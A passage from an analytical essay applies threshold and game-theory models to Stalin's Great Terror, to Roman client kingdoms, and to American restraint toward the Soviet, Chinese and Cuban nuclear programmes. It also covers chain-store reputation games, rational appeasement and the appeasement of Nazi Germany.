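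The formula comes from the 2007 draft, which says that a ruler with perfect information would remove α − θ, or 5 percent in the example. The formula actually gives about 5.3 percent, because removing people also shrinks the population in which the remaining enemies live. This small error doesn't affect the argument.

### Why zero is out of reach

The ruler in the example accepts some remaining threat, since he stops when enemies are down to 5 percent. Suppose he wants none. With ρ = 0.7, the most he can do in one sweep is remove all 34 percent of the population labeled as enemies. The police miss 3 in every 10 enemies, so enemies equal to 3 percent of the original population are still at large. Since 66 percent of the population survives, enemies make up 3 / 66, or about 4.5 percent, of the survivors. He has removed a third of his subjects and more than halved the share of enemies, but that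 share is still far from zero.

He could order the police to label the survivors again. If their new mistakes are unrelated to their old ones, a second sweep removes another 21 percent of the original population. More than half the population is then gone, and 2 percent of the survivors are still enemies. Even with better police (ρ = 0.95), about 0.6 percent of the survivors are still enemies after one sweep. Unless the police are never wrong, a ruler with zero tolerance can keep removing people until almost nobody is left.

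Better information cuts the number of victims once a ruler has decided on repression, from 32 percent of the population to 8 percent in the example. It also makes him more likely to choose repression. In the model, the ruler loses something, such as a worker, with each person he removes, and his alternative is to hold an election that he might lose. Suppose he would rather risk the election than remove more than 20 percent of the population. With poor police he would have to remove 32 percent, so he holds the election and nobody dies. He chooses repression if he has good police, because he then has to remove only 8 percent.

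### How well does the model fit 1937?

Gregory, Schröder and Sonin think their model explains why Stalin had many more people killed in 1937–38 than in 1930. In 1930 his targets were easy to recognise by their land, livestock and hired labour. By 1937 he believed hidden enemies were everywhere. The NKVD had far more information by then, including some 500,000 informants, but Gregory, Schröder and Sonin argue that it was worse at picking out enemies. Yezhov's categories were vague, and much of the evidence came from torture or from neighbours with a grudge. In the model, believing there are more enemies (a higher α) and being worse at identifying them (a lower ρ) both raise the number of victims.

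This is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. *The dictator's approach to electoral patterns* (Sonin, 2008) says only that the model is consistent with the facts, and three campaigns by one ruler could hardly prove more. Nobody has measured α, θ or ρ. The paper infers them from the same history it tries to explain, so a good fit is easy to get. The draft is also inconsistent about θ, because it rates Stalin as more secure in 1937 than in 1930 but elsewhere lists 1937 among his periods of insecurity.

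A second version of the model gives a conviction rate that can be checked against the actual one. In this version, the police arrest people at random and convict those they label as enemies. The share of prisoners they convict is ρα + (1 − ρ)(1 − α), which is 14 percent with the good police in the example and 34 percent with the poor ones. This share is always below 50 percent if enemies are a minority and the police do better than chance. The actual rate was about a third in 1930, which is consistent with the formula, but about 85 percent in 1937, which is well above its limit.

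The arrests of 1937 were not random, which may account for some of the difference. But the interrogators had probably also stopped trying to separate the guilty from the innocent. The head of one team in a small Siberian town complained that he could process only three cases a day, then submitted 260 cases for execution in less than two weeks. In the model, the ruler can't change how accurate the police are, but Stalin's pressure on them probably made them much less accurate.

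The national operations are a bigger difficulty. Gregory and colleagues describe the information behind them as extremely good, because internal passports recorded each person's nationality. But being listed as Polish didn't show that someone was disloyal, and the police knew this. One officer told a Polish prisoner that the police had nothing against him, but that he had to sign because he was a Pole. Even the nationality was often wrong. In the Perm region, only 390 of the 4,142 people the NKVD arrested in its operation against Germans were German.

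In the model, the number of enemies is also fixed before the killing starts, but Stalin's earlier campaign against the kulaks had probably added to his. Most of the kulaks whom the police had imprisoned or deported in the early 1930s were still alive in 1937, and many were coming home with good reason to hate him. Stalin kept the mass operations secret, which suggests he understood that repression could make enemies. The police told families that executed relatives had been sentenced to prison. If Stalin had mainly wanted to frighten the population, he would have had more reason to publicise the executions.

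### War, false intelligence, ambition and character

The historian Oleg Khlevniuk stresses Stalin's fear of a fifth column, meaning hidden enemy supporters who would rise up when war came. Germany and Japan were hostile, and Stalin worried that they would recruit among the minorities along his borders. Khlevniuk quotes Stalin as saying that it takes a thousand people to build a bridge and one to destroy it. In old age, Stalin's closest deputy, Vyacheslav Molotov, defended the Terror by saying that it had left the Germans without a fifth column in 1941.

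This is the reasoning of preventive war applied to a ruler's own subjects, and it involves a similar commitment problem. A former kulak might have been willing to promise loyalty in return for his life, but he could not guarantee that he would keep the promise if the Germans arrived. *Violent Repression as a Commitment Problem*, a comparative study of authoritarian regimes between 1996 and 2008, finds that regimes may kill civilians early because the civilians cannot commit to not mobilising later, especially where food is short and towns are well developed. The study makes this mechanism more believable, but it covers different regimes in a later period, so it does not show that the mechanism motivated Stalin.

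The fifth-column explanation accounts well for the national operations and for the deportation of Koreans from the Pacific border to Central Asia. It explains less well why the purges also reached cattle thieves and old people. When officials asked Yezhov about arresting people in their seventies and eighties, he told them to shoot anyone who could stand, though few people of that age could have done much to help a German army.

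Other historians accept that Stalin was afraid and trace his fear partly to faulty intelligence. James Harris, in *The Great Fear* (2016), argues that Soviet intelligence-gathering persistently exaggerated foreign threats and domestic plots, so the leaders felt much less secure than they were. The police had also suspected for years that foreign agents were infiltrating the officer corps, and by mid-1937 Stalin believed it. Peter Whitewood argues in *The Red Army and the Great Terror* (2015) that Stalin attacked his high command out of a mistaken sense of weakness.

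Torture could produce such false intelligence quickly. In one Novosibirsk case, a prisoner named five fellow conspirators and two witnesses. If each conspirator had named five more, and so on, the fourth round of confessions would have produced 625 new names. An NKVD office that failed to pursue those names risked being accused of protecting enemies, so it had reason to ask for a higher limit.

But Stalin knew how the police were getting their confessions. In a telegram of January 1939, he confirmed that the party leadership had permitted torture since 1937. He may have believed the confessions anyway, but his remarks about 5 percent suggest that he may not have cared much whether a particular one was true.

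Officials had their own reasons to raise the numbers. Before the order came out, the NKVD in Western Siberia proposed shooting 10,924 people. It received a limit of 5,000 but went on to obtain nearly 14,000 death sentences, and its officers were delighted to reach second place among the regions. Yezhov replaced the NKVD chief in Ukraine with a more fanatical man, even though his predecessor had arrested 160,000 people. Some policemen picked victims with large apartments, which the NKVD then took over.

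Competition of this kind explains how the operation grew much better than it explains how it began or ended. Stalin started the mass operations with a telegram and stopped them with a decree on 17 November 1938. The 1930 campaign is the best comparison, because local officials asked for higher limits then too. The leadership refused, and the police exceeded their limit by less than a tenth. In 1937 the leadership encouraged the requests, and executions rose fivefold. Zealous subordinates therefore seem to have had this much influence only because Stalin wanted them to.

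The remaining explanation is Stalin's personality. Vincent Barnett, a historian of economics, objected that the Terror looks rational only from the point of view of a dictator paranoid about his position. Harrison (2006) replies in *The Rational-Choice Dictator* that extreme suspicion doesn't require a mental illness. A risk-averse dictator would probably rather see plots that don't exist than miss real ones. Harrison adds that calling Stalin paranoid ends an enquiry that could continue if we assumed he was rational.

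Harrison's last point is about which assumption is more useful to a social scientist, and it has no bearing on which is true. The timing of the Terror is better evidence. Stalin's character presumably changed little between 1930 and 1938, but he first rebuked officials who punished the wrong peasants, then encouraged them, and then shut the whole operation down. His character alone can't explain those changes. But it may explain why he reacted to the danger of war on such a scale, when other governments that feared the same war did nothing comparable.

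The distinction between a rational Stalin and a paranoid one is also less sharp than Barnett and Harrison suggest. Gregory and colleagues concede that it is hard to imagine many of the victims posing even a future threat. They preserve their model by accepting Stalin's own view of who his enemies were. A ruler who imagines that 10 percent of his subjects are enemies, when only 1 percent are, will behave exactly like a sane ruler who really does face 10 percent. The model can show that Stalin's actions followed from his beliefs, but those beliefs may have been absurd.

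On this evidence, fear of war probably did most to determine when the purges happened and which nationalities they targeted, while torture and competition among officials multiplied the number of victims. Stalin chose to let that happen and could have stopped it earlier. How far he believed in the plots is less clear, because the archives record his orders much more fully than his thoughts.

### Did the Terror make Stalin safer?

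Stalin kept power until he died in March 1953, so he succeeded by the model's standard. The purges left almost nobody with the reputation or the following to replace him. After the first disastrous defeats by the Germans in 1941, he reportedly expected his Politburo colleagues to dismiss him. They did not, and he led the war effort as head of a new State Defence Committee.

Stalin might have kept power without the purges. He already had undisputed control of the party by 1937, and historians have found no convincing evidence of a plot in the army. As with Osirak, nobody can know what would have happened otherwise. The case that the mass operations protected him is even weaker. An elderly priest in Siberia could not have removed Stalin from office even if he wanted to, and hundreds of thousands of such people could have done so only by organising a revolt while the NKVD watched them.

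The purge of the army carried a more obvious risk. Stalin had three of his five marshals killed, along with most of the commanders of corps and divisions. Overall, the purge removed a smaller share of officers than the quarter to a half that older accounts claimed. Using archival figures, the Red Army historian Roger Reese found that about 34,000 officers lost their posts, about a third of them were back by 1940, and permanent losses were below 10 percent of the officer corps in both 1937 and 1938.

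Historians disagree about how much the purge of the army contributed to the defeats of 1941. Khrushchev blamed the purge in his 1956 speech, though he had an interest in blaming Stalin. The strongest argument for his view is that the losses were concentrated among the most experienced commanders, and that the survivors had learned not to show initiative or report bad news. But the army more than tripled in size between 1937 and 1941, so it would have been badly short of trained officers even without the purge. Stalin also refused to believe repeated warnings that Germany was about to invade, which left his forces unprepared whoever commanded them.

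Stalin had people shot on the slightest suspicion of working for Germany, but he dismissed good evidence that the German army was about to attack. A low threshold for acting against one kind of threat therefore does not guarantee alertness to another. A low threshold may even reduce that alertness, if intelligence officers who have watched their colleagues disappear become afraid to contradict the ruler.

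The threshold formula covers a single risk, but Stalin faced at least two, a coup and a military defeat. Killing his best commanders may have made a coup less likely, but it probably made a defeat somewhat more likely, and a defeat could also have ended his rule. Whether the purge reduced his total risk depends on how likely a coup was to begin with. If there was no plot, he weakened his army for very little gain.

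### Why a secure ruler might kill more

In the model by Gregory, Schröder and Sonin, a more secure ruler eliminates fewer people. If θ rises from 0.05 to 0.06 in the example with poor police, the share he has to remove falls from 32 percent to 27 percent. But Jun Koga Sudduth's *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (2017) compares many dictatorships and finds that rulers tend to purge their rivals when a coup is least likely. Because a purge gives its targets a reason to strike first, a ruler who fears a coup has to wait until his rivals are too weak to resist before he moves against them.

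Stalin's career fits this pattern. In 1930 he had only just won control of the Politburo, which still sometimes overruled him, and he was too weak to have his opponents killed, but by 1937 he was strong enough. Gregory and colleagues have to explain why he killed more people in 1937 by arguing that worse information and more perceived enemies outweighed his greater security. At least for the elite, Sudduth's finding allows the simpler explanation that he killed his rivals once it was safe.

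This conflicts only partly with the model. Sudduth studied purges of the elite, which Gregory and colleagues deliberately left out. Their model also addresses two questions, whether a ruler represses at all and how many people he then removes. A secure ruler who still has more enemies than he can tolerate needs to remove fewer people, so repression is less of a burden and he should be more willing to choose it. According to one proposition in their draft, repression becomes more attractive as the ruler becomes less secure, but the proof in the appendix shows the opposite. The proof is correct and consistent with Sudduth's account of when a ruler will act.

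They still differ about numbers, because the model holds the quality of information fixed while the ruler's security changes. The economist Ronald Wintrobe, whose work Harrison discusses, gives a reason to doubt that information quality stays fixed. The more powerful a dictator becomes, the less he can trust anyone who claims to be loyal, because enemies and supporters all have to say the same thing. Suppose a ruler's θ rises from 0.05 to 0.06 as he gains power, but the accuracy of his police falls from 0.95 to 0.7 because nobody dares to speak honestly. The share of the population he has to kill then more than triples, from 8 percent to 27 percent, even though he is safer than before.

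## Why did some dominant powers leave weak rivals alone?

Stalin had more people killed as his hold on power grew firmer. Other dominant powers showed more restraint. Rome left small kingdoms standing along its frontiers for generations, and the United States twice considered attacking an enemy that was building a nuclear bomb but decided against it both times. The stronger side usually held back because it expected an attack to do more harm than it prevented, or because it thought it could use or deter the rival, and seldom because it trusted the rival.

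### Rome's client kingdoms

The early Roman emperors had about 300,000 soldiers to hold frontiers that ran from the English Channel to the Euphrates. Governing every border territory directly would have kept many of them on garrison duty. Rome therefore let many local kings keep their thrones, as long as they followed its lead in foreign affairs and sent troops when it asked. Historians call their states client kingdoms.

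The kings kept order at their own expense and dealt with small raids before they reached a Roman province. They also supplied soldiers. The future emperor Vespasian had about 60,000 men when he marched against a Jewish revolt in AD 67. Four allied kings had sent about 15,000 of them, according to the historian Josephus, who commanded rebels in that war.

The strategist Edward Luttwak argued in 1976 that Rome's client states handled minor threats so that the legions could concentrate on major ones. Many ancient historians doubt that any emperor planned so neat a system, but the arrangement freed troops either way. *Rational Appeasement* (Treisman 2004) attributes Rome's survival partly to border concessions that kept forces available elsewhere.

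Rome annexed a client kingdom when it expected to gain more from ruling directly, or when it stopped trusting the king. Tiberius took over Cappadocia, in what is now Turkey, after its elderly king died in AD 17, and used the revenue to halve a sales tax. In AD 72 the governor of Syria reported that the king of neighbouring Commagene was plotting with Parthia, the only power nearby that could match Rome. Josephus was not sure the report was honest. Rome could ignore a weak king's disloyalty in most places, but Commagene's capital controlled a crossing of the Euphrates, and a disloyal king there could let a Parthian army across. Vespasian annexed the kingdom, although its king had sent him troops only five years earlier.

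Annexation could also provoke revolt. When the king of the Iceni in eastern Britain died around AD 60, Roman officials seized his kingdom and flogged his widow, Boudica. She led a revolt that destroyed three towns and killed 70,000 people, according to the Roman historian Tacitus, who probably inflated the number.

Most of Rome's client kings were obedient as well as weak, so Rome's tolerance of them is only modest evidence of how it would treat a weak state it regarded as an enemy. Rome had destroyed Carthage but left Numidia, a Roman ally, in place.

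### The American atomic monopoly, 1945–1949

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. American officials knew the monopoly would end, though most expected it to last longer. The Soviet Union was hostile and close to getting the bomb, so the United States should have had a strong motive for preventive war.

Some prominent people did argue for using the American atomic monopoly while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought that a ruthlessly realistic country would destroy any unfriendly state's capacity to make atomic weapons. The Office of Net Assessment names Winston Churchill and the philosopher Bertrand Russell among those who made the same argument. Perkins (1994) explains that Russell wanted the West to threaten war unless the Soviet Union accepted international control of atomic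 energy, and hoped the threat would be enough.

It is hard to say how widely American officials shared these views. Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war became widespread after 1945, but that leaders were often cryptic about it because striking first offended a powerful American ideal. In *The Cold War and After*, the historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that the impulse towards preventive war was much stronger than many scholars had realised, and says his own research changed his mind. The reviewers in *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1* (Jervis, Betts and colleagues, 2012) praise his use of the documents, but two think he takes the argument too far. Richard Betts objects that Trachtenberg gives too little weight to the difference between preventive and preemptive war. That difference affects how many officials count as advocates of preventive war, since a general who wanted to hit Soviet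 bombers just before they took off was asking for a preemptive strike.

The military case for an attack was weak. The first joint American war plan, drawn up in 1946, called for dropping 196 atomic bombs on 20 Soviet cities if the Soviet Union attacked an American ally, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans*. The United States had about nine bombs at the time, and its bombers could not reach their targets without foreign bases. By May 1949 the United States had many more bombs, but a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that even an atomic attack on seventy cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. Holloway notes that the planners assumed the same in their next emergency war plan.

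The fullest official discussion of a preventive attack on the Soviet Union is in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a secret review of strategy from April 1950. The American nuclear monopoly had ended by then, but the United States still had far more bombs. *NSC 68* predicted that after a surprise American attack, the Soviet army would still be able to overrun most or all of Europe and Asia. A long war would follow, and many of the people the United States wanted to protect would die in it. This objection was even stronger during the monopoly, when the United States had fewer bombs.

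The threshold formula shows how such an attack could have been a mistake even if a later nuclear war was certain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that war in 1948 would have caused half the loss of a later nuclear war and removed 40 percent of the risk of one. The action threshold would then be 0.5 / 0.4, or 125 percent, which is higher than any probability can be. The threshold may be this high even for a country that no rival could conquer, as the United States was in 1948, because it had no quick way to remove the Soviet threat.

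*NSC 68* also raised moral objections. It said that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans and that responsibility for it would be "morally corrosive". It connected this to a practical worry that a victor whom other countries saw as the aggressor would find it difficult to build a stable order after the war. It made an exception for a blow against an enemy attack that was already on its way. In September 1950, President Harry Truman publicly called preventive war a weapon of dictators, and the Air Force suspended the head of its war college that month after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week.

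The Office of Net Assessment considers moral aversion the most important reason for American restraint. That may be right, but we can't tell from the evidence, because there were both moral and military arguments against attacking. A better test would be a case in which officials rejected an attack that looked easy. Levy points out that American attitudes to preventive war have varied over time, as the 2003 invasion of Iraq suggests.

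American officials also had reason to hope that the United States could outgrow the Soviet Union, and a state that can outgrow its rival has less need to attack it. According to *NSC 68*, the Soviet economy produced about $65 billion in 1949, compared with $255 billion for the United States. The Soviet Union spent 14 percent of its output on its armed forces and the United States only 6 percent, but the United States still spent more, about $15 billion against $9 billion. *NSC 68* acknowledged that the Soviet Union got more fighting power for each dollar. It warned that the balance would become dangerous by 1954 if nothing changed, and recommended a rapid build-up of American and allied strength.

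The Cold War ended without a nuclear war, so the decision looks good in hindsight. But it was a gamble, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 could easily have ended in nuclear war.

### China's bomb, 1963–64

By the early 1960s, the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons and China had none. The Chinese nuclear programme alarmed President John F. Kennedy, and this time there were only a few sites to destroy. Burr and Richelson (2000) reconstructed the debate from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*. The National Security Archive (2001), where both men worked, reports that Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing the sites or sending covert teams to sabotage them, and that his aides discussed preventive action with senior officials from Taiwan.

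In July 1963, Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would take action against China's nuclear programme or accept American action. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy had a joint attack in mind. Khrushchev showed no interest, although he was quarrelling bitterly with China.

Meanwhile, State Department analysts were studying what China could do with a bomb. In October 1963 they concluded that it would have "direct military value" as a deterrent against an attack on Chinese territory, as the National Security Archive reports. A Chinese bomb would thus make it harder for the United States to attack China, which it mostly did not want to do. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes the analysts' view that even intercontinental missiles would not "eliminate this basic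 asymmetry" between the two countries. China could do terrible damage with a few bombs, but the United States could destroy China in return. The analysts expected China to keep causing the same kinds of trouble, such as border fighting and support for revolutionaries, and saw no need to change American policy.

The title of The Diplomat's article overstates the study's influence. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, received the study favourably, but that does not show that Washington would have attacked without it. Lyndon Johnson, who became president when Kennedy was killed in November 1963, was running for election in 1964 as the candidate of restraint. In September 1964 he and his advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it without provocation. They left open the option of destroying China's nuclear sites if the two countries went to war for some other reason.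 China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

An attack might also have hit the wrong target. American analysts had expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium. Bombing the plant they thought was making plutonium would have left the source of the uranium untouched.

The Soviet Union also held back from attacking China. According to Prebeck, it considered preventive attacks in 1969, when the two countries were fighting on their border. Three years later President Richard Nixon visited Beijing, and the United States began to use China as a partner against the Soviet Union. None of the American officials who let China's test go ahead in 1964 had counted on this partnership, but attacking China then would have made it much harder to form.

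Fear of losing mattered much less in 1964 than in 1948, because the United States could have bombed China's nuclear sites with little difficulty. Johnson's advisers judged that an attack would gain little, since deterrence would work anyway, and would seriously risk a wider war in Asia. Their confidence in deterrence depended on believing that Mao Zedong would behave rationally, which many people at the time did not find obvious.

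### Cuba after 1962

Cuba lies about 90 miles from Florida and had a hostile communist government from the early 1960s. When American aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missiles there in October 1962, several of Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb them and then invade. Kennedy chose a naval blockade. The air force could not promise to destroy every missile, an attack might have led to war with the Soviet Union, and his brother Robert compared a surprise strike to Pearl Harbor. Khrushchev removed the missiles after Kennedy promised not to invade and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

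The United States, however, tolerated Fidel Castro's survival only in that it stopped short of invading Cuba. It kept up a trade embargo and for some years sponsored sabotage. A Senate committee later found evidence of at least eight CIA plots to kill Castro between 1960 and 1965.

Kennedy's promise not to invade Cuba depended on inspections there, which Castro refused, so Castro could not rely on the promise alone. Soviet protection made it more believable, because an invasion might have brought a Soviet move against West Berlin. That protection ended when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. The United States tightened the embargo in the 1990s but still did not invade. By then Cuba was poor, had no foreign missiles and was not getting stronger. In the shifting-power model, a dominant state has no reason to attack a rival in that position. An invasion would also have left the United States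 to govern some eleven million people, many of whom would have resisted.

### Should a strong power make an example of small challengers?

A government that leaves one small enemy alone may worry about encouraging others. Economists study this problem with a story about a firm that has a shop in each of 20 towns. A local competitor in each town decides in turn whether to open a rival shop. If the competitor stays out, it earns 1 from some other business and the firm earns 5 in that town. If the competitor enters and the firm shares the market, each earns 2. If the firm starts a price war instead, both earn nothing.

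Backward induction solves the game by working out the last decision first. In town 20, the firm has no later competitors to scare off. If the competitor there enters, the firm will share the market, since sharing earns it 2 and a price war earns it 0. The competitor can therefore enter safely, and does. In town 19, a price war would be worthwhile only if it scared off the competitor in town 20, but that competitor will enter anyway. The firm therefore shares in town 19 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town. All 20 competitors enter and the firm earns 40, when it would have earned 100 if it had scared them all off.

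Reinhard Selten published this result in 1978 and called it the chain-store paradox. The logic is correct, but a real firm would probably fight the first few competitors to deter the rest.

In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that a little doubt about an established firm's preferences is enough to make it rational for the firm to fight new competitors. In their models, competitors believe there is a small chance that the firm is "tough", meaning that it prefers a price war to sharing a market. An ordinary firm then has a reason to imitate a tough one, because if it ever shares a market, it reveals that it is ordinary and every later competitor enters.

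With these payoffs, a competitor stays out if it thinks a price war is more than 50 percent likely. Only a tough firm would fight in the last town, so the competitor there stays out only if it thinks the firm is more than 50 percent likely to be tough. In town 19, a 25 percent chance that the firm is tough is enough, because an ordinary firm might fight too. If ordinary firms always fought in town 19, a price war there would be no evidence of toughness, and the last competitor would enter anyway. If they never fought there, a price war would prove that the firm was tough, so an ordinary firm would want to start one. In equilibrium, an ordinary firm fights one time in three. Out of 100 firms, 25 are tough and fight, and another 25 are ordinary and fight. The competitor in town 19 therefore faces a 50 percent chance of a price war, which is just enough to keep it out.

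The chance of toughness that keeps a competitor out halves again with each earlier town.

| Towns left, including this one | Chance of toughness needed to keep the competitor out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 3.1% |
| 7 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 0.1% |

If competitors initially think there is only a 1 percent chance that the firm is tough, the first 14 stay out. If they put the chance at 0.1 percent, the first 11 still stay out. Fighting becomes likely only near the end, when the firm has little future business left to protect.

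The argument seems to favour zero tolerance, since any concession to a small challenger invites the others to try. But the firm never has to fight in the towns where its reputation works best. An outside observer therefore can't tell whether a power that seldom attacks small rivals is tolerant or so feared that none of them dares to challenge it.

### When each fight uses up strength

The chain store can fight a price war in one town without weakening itself in the next. Treisman argues that states can rarely do the same, because a war against one enemy may leave a state with limited forces and many possible enemies too weak to deter the next.

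Suppose a power collects 12 from each of two smaller states, which decide in turn whether to defy it. A fight costs each side 10. A strong power that fights still collects the 12, while a weak one collects nothing. The smaller states think there is a 60 percent chance that the power is strong. The table shows what a strong power earns in total if the first state defies it.

| | It concedes to the first state | It fights the first state |
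|---|---|---|
| Fighting does not weaken it | 2 | 14 |
| Fighting halves what it can collect in a second fight | 12 | 2 |

In the first row, even a weak power would fight to look strong, so a concession would convince the second state that the power was weak, and that state would defy it too. A strong power that conceded to the first state would then have to fight the second, for a net gain of 12 − 10 = 2. If it fights the first state instead, it gains 2 there and the second state pays 12 without a fight.

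In the second row, a power that has already fought would have to spend another 10 to collect only 6 from the second state. The second state knows this and defies the power. A power that concedes to the first state keeps its full strength. The second state then has a 60 percent chance of losing 22 in a fight, an average loss of 13.2, so it would rather pay 12. Conceding doesn't damage the power's reputation either, because a strong power would have done the same.

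Treisman calls this rational appeasement, where appeasement means making one-sided concessions to avoid or delay a conflict. He finds, surprisingly, that a power has more reason to concede now if it expects especially warlike challengers later, because it will need its strength for them. He also finds that a power should demand less from states that have little to lose by fighting, and that it can lower its demands before they rebel.

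His main example is Britain, which gave way to the United States in three disputes between 1895 and 1902, over Venezuela's border, a Central American canal and Alaska's border. Britain was worried about France and Russia, and the Boer War drew 300,000 British troops to South Africa. When French and British expeditions met at Fashoda in Sudan in 1898, Britain mobilised its navy and France backed down, although the chain-store argument implies that France should have taken Britain's first concession to the United States as a sign of weakness.

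Spain did the opposite under Philip IV, whose ministers fought almost every challenger to protect the monarchy's reputation. An intervention in Italy forced them to cut spending on the army in the Netherlands from 39 million florins in 1621–25 to 29 million in 1626–30. Spain's wars did not intimidate the Dutch, who captured the Spanish treasure fleet in 1628. By 1640 Spain could not prevent revolts in Catalonia and Portugal.

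Treisman offers these cases as illustrations, not as tests of his model. Fashoda is also ambiguous, because the Royal Navy was stronger than the French fleet, so France might have backed down whatever Britain had done over Venezuela. But he cites other research that found only sketchy evidence that governments judge a state irresolute after it backs down, which weakens the case for fighting every rival.

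Treisman's argument applies less well to a power that can defeat small challengers with almost no effort. He accepts that a firm with many small markets could fight repeatedly without losing credibility. The first row of the table fits such an actor better, and making an example of a challenger may be worthwhile. Treisman doubts that any state has been in that position, since even the United States claimed to be able to fight only two wars at once. Levy makes the related point that preventive war weakens the attacker as well as the target, which matters more when several other great powers are waiting to take advantage.

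### Why dominance has not always brought peace

The United States held back from attacking China and Cuba at a time when the Soviet Union could have made an attack more dangerous. That danger disappeared with the end of the Cold War, and Nuno Monteiro's *Unrest Assured* (2011) found that the United States was at war for 13 of the next 22 years. Those 22 years made up less than a tenth of American history but included more than a quarter of the country's time at war.

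Monteiro argues that a small state in a quarrel with the only great power has no other great power to protect it. The small state cannot be sure that the great power will leave it alone, so it has a strong reason to arm, preferably with nuclear weapons. This gives the great power a reason to attack before those weapons are ready. Dominance can therefore lead weaker states to become threats.

Eleven of the 13 years of war Monteiro counts come from the overlapping wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, so his result depends heavily on a few decisions made after the September 11 attacks. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the count, and it suggests that Cold War restraint is a poor guide to how a power behaves when it has no equal.

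The political scientist Todd Sechser asked a related question in *Goliath's Curse* (2010): why do weak states so often refuse the demands of much stronger ones? He argues that they fear further demands. Suppose a strong state demands land worth 10, and the weak state would lose 30 by fighting. The weak state would do better to give up the land if that were the only demand, but if it expects three more of the same size to follow, it stands to lose 40 by giving way and will fight. A stronger opponent can more easily come back for more. The strong state could offer something in return, but it doesn't know how much the weak state fears future demands, so it may offer too little.

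In the autumn of 1939, Stalin demanded that Finland give him land near Leningrad and a naval base, and offered about twice as much land elsewhere in exchange. Finland refused, and the Soviet Union invaded. The Finns lost about a tenth of their territory but kept their independence. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania accepted Soviet bases that autumn, and Stalin annexed all three in 1940.

If Sechser is right, a dominant power may find it harder to tolerate a weak rival than it might expect. Even if it would rather accept a modest concession than fight, it may end up at war because its strength makes its assurances unconvincing. The problem eases if it makes no demands, which was largely Washington's approach to China's nuclear programme in 1964.

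### Germany in the 1930s

The best-known case against tolerance is the rise of Nazi Germany. When Adolf Hitler came to power in 1933, the Treaty of Versailles still limited the German army to 100,000 men. In March 1936 he sent troops into the Rhineland, the border region that the treaty required Germany to leave undefended. Britain and France could probably have defeated him then, but they waited, and in 1940 Germany conquered France in six weeks.

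Britain and France were not fully dominant powers, because they also had to consider Italy and Japan. But they were much stronger than Germany at first and could see it growing stronger, so in Levy's terms they should have had a powerful preventive motive.

Levy summarises work he did with Norrin Ripsman, which argues that British leaders saw the danger from Germany but expected the shift in power to be temporary. Britain had started to rearm later than Germany and hoped to catch up. A government that expects to be stronger in three years should delay a war if it can, so on this account appeasement was meant to buy time. Levy adds that France worried most about the German army and Britain about air attack.

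The forecast was partly right. Britain built about 15,000 aircraft in 1940, and Germany built roughly 11,000. But by then Germany controlled most of western Europe and had defeated France, the ally whose army Britain's plans depended on.

Britain also lacked the forces to fight everywhere. Treisman quotes its military chiefs, who warned in December 1937 that they could not foresee being able to defend the empire "against Germany, Italy and Japan at the same time". In 1934 Neville Chamberlain, later the prime minister most closely associated with appeasement, had proposed spending less on the empire and more on an air force that could deter Hitler. He even suggested no longer defending the naval base at Singapore, but his colleagues refused.

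Scott Silverstone, who described the preventive war paradox, argues that British and French leaders also held back in 1936 because they feared that even a successful war would divide their own people and leave an unstable peace that Germans would regard as illegitimate. Levy finds this explanation important but thinks it needs more evidence.

Leaders were also unsure what Hitler wanted. Treisman discusses an earlier model by Powell in which each concession helps a declining state learn what its rising rival wants, but also gives the rival time to grow. Concessions will satisfy a rival with limited aims, so war would be a waste, but if the rival's aims are unlimited, the declining state should fight as soon as possible. Hitler removed most of the doubt in March 1939, when he occupied the Czech lands, whose people he could not claim were Germans. Britain then promised to defend Poland, but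 Germany had become far harder to defeat than it was in 1936.

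## Was it risk aversion that separated those who struck from those who held back?

In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor that might never have led to a nuclear weapon, while in 1936 Britain and France let a far more dangerous Germany rearm. Risk aversion need not explain the difference, because an actor can strike early without being risk-averse. It is also very hard to tell from a ruler's conduct whether he was risk-averse.

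### What an attack on an unlikely threat reveals

Suppose that four governments learn of a threat that a neutral expert would give a 1 percent chance of happening. The expert estimates that the threat would cause a loss of 1,000 if it happened, and that attacking would cause a loss of 50 and halve the risk. The action threshold is therefore 10 percent, as before, but all four governments attack. The first thinks the chance is 15 percent. The second accepts the 1 percent but fears a loss of 20,000. The third expects to lose only 4 by attacking. The fourth accepts all the expert's estimates but is so risk-averse that it will accept a certain loss far larger than the average loss from the threat in order to reduce the risk. The first three would have attacked even if they were risk-neutral, and an outsider who saw only the attacks could not tell which government had which reason.

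Harrison points out that researchers can infer people's preferences from their choices if they can also observe what people give up by choosing. That works for a householder buying insurance, because the premium is known and so, roughly, are the odds of a fire. It works badly for rulers, whose estimates are mostly private. Harrison's own example, the risk-averse dictator who would rather imagine plots than miss real ones, has the same problem. Stalin lost very little by killing a harmless man and might have lost his life by missing a real plotter, so he could have preferred to imagine plots without being risk-averse.

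Choosing or avoiding an uncertain course doesn't by itself reveal someone's attitude to risk, because anyone will choose it if it looks good enough and avoid it if it looks bad enough. O'Neill (1998), in *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory*, found scholars throughout his field mistakenly inferring attitudes to risk from such choices. They had called Britain and France risk-takers for intervening at Suez in 1956, and President Eisenhower cautious for staying out.

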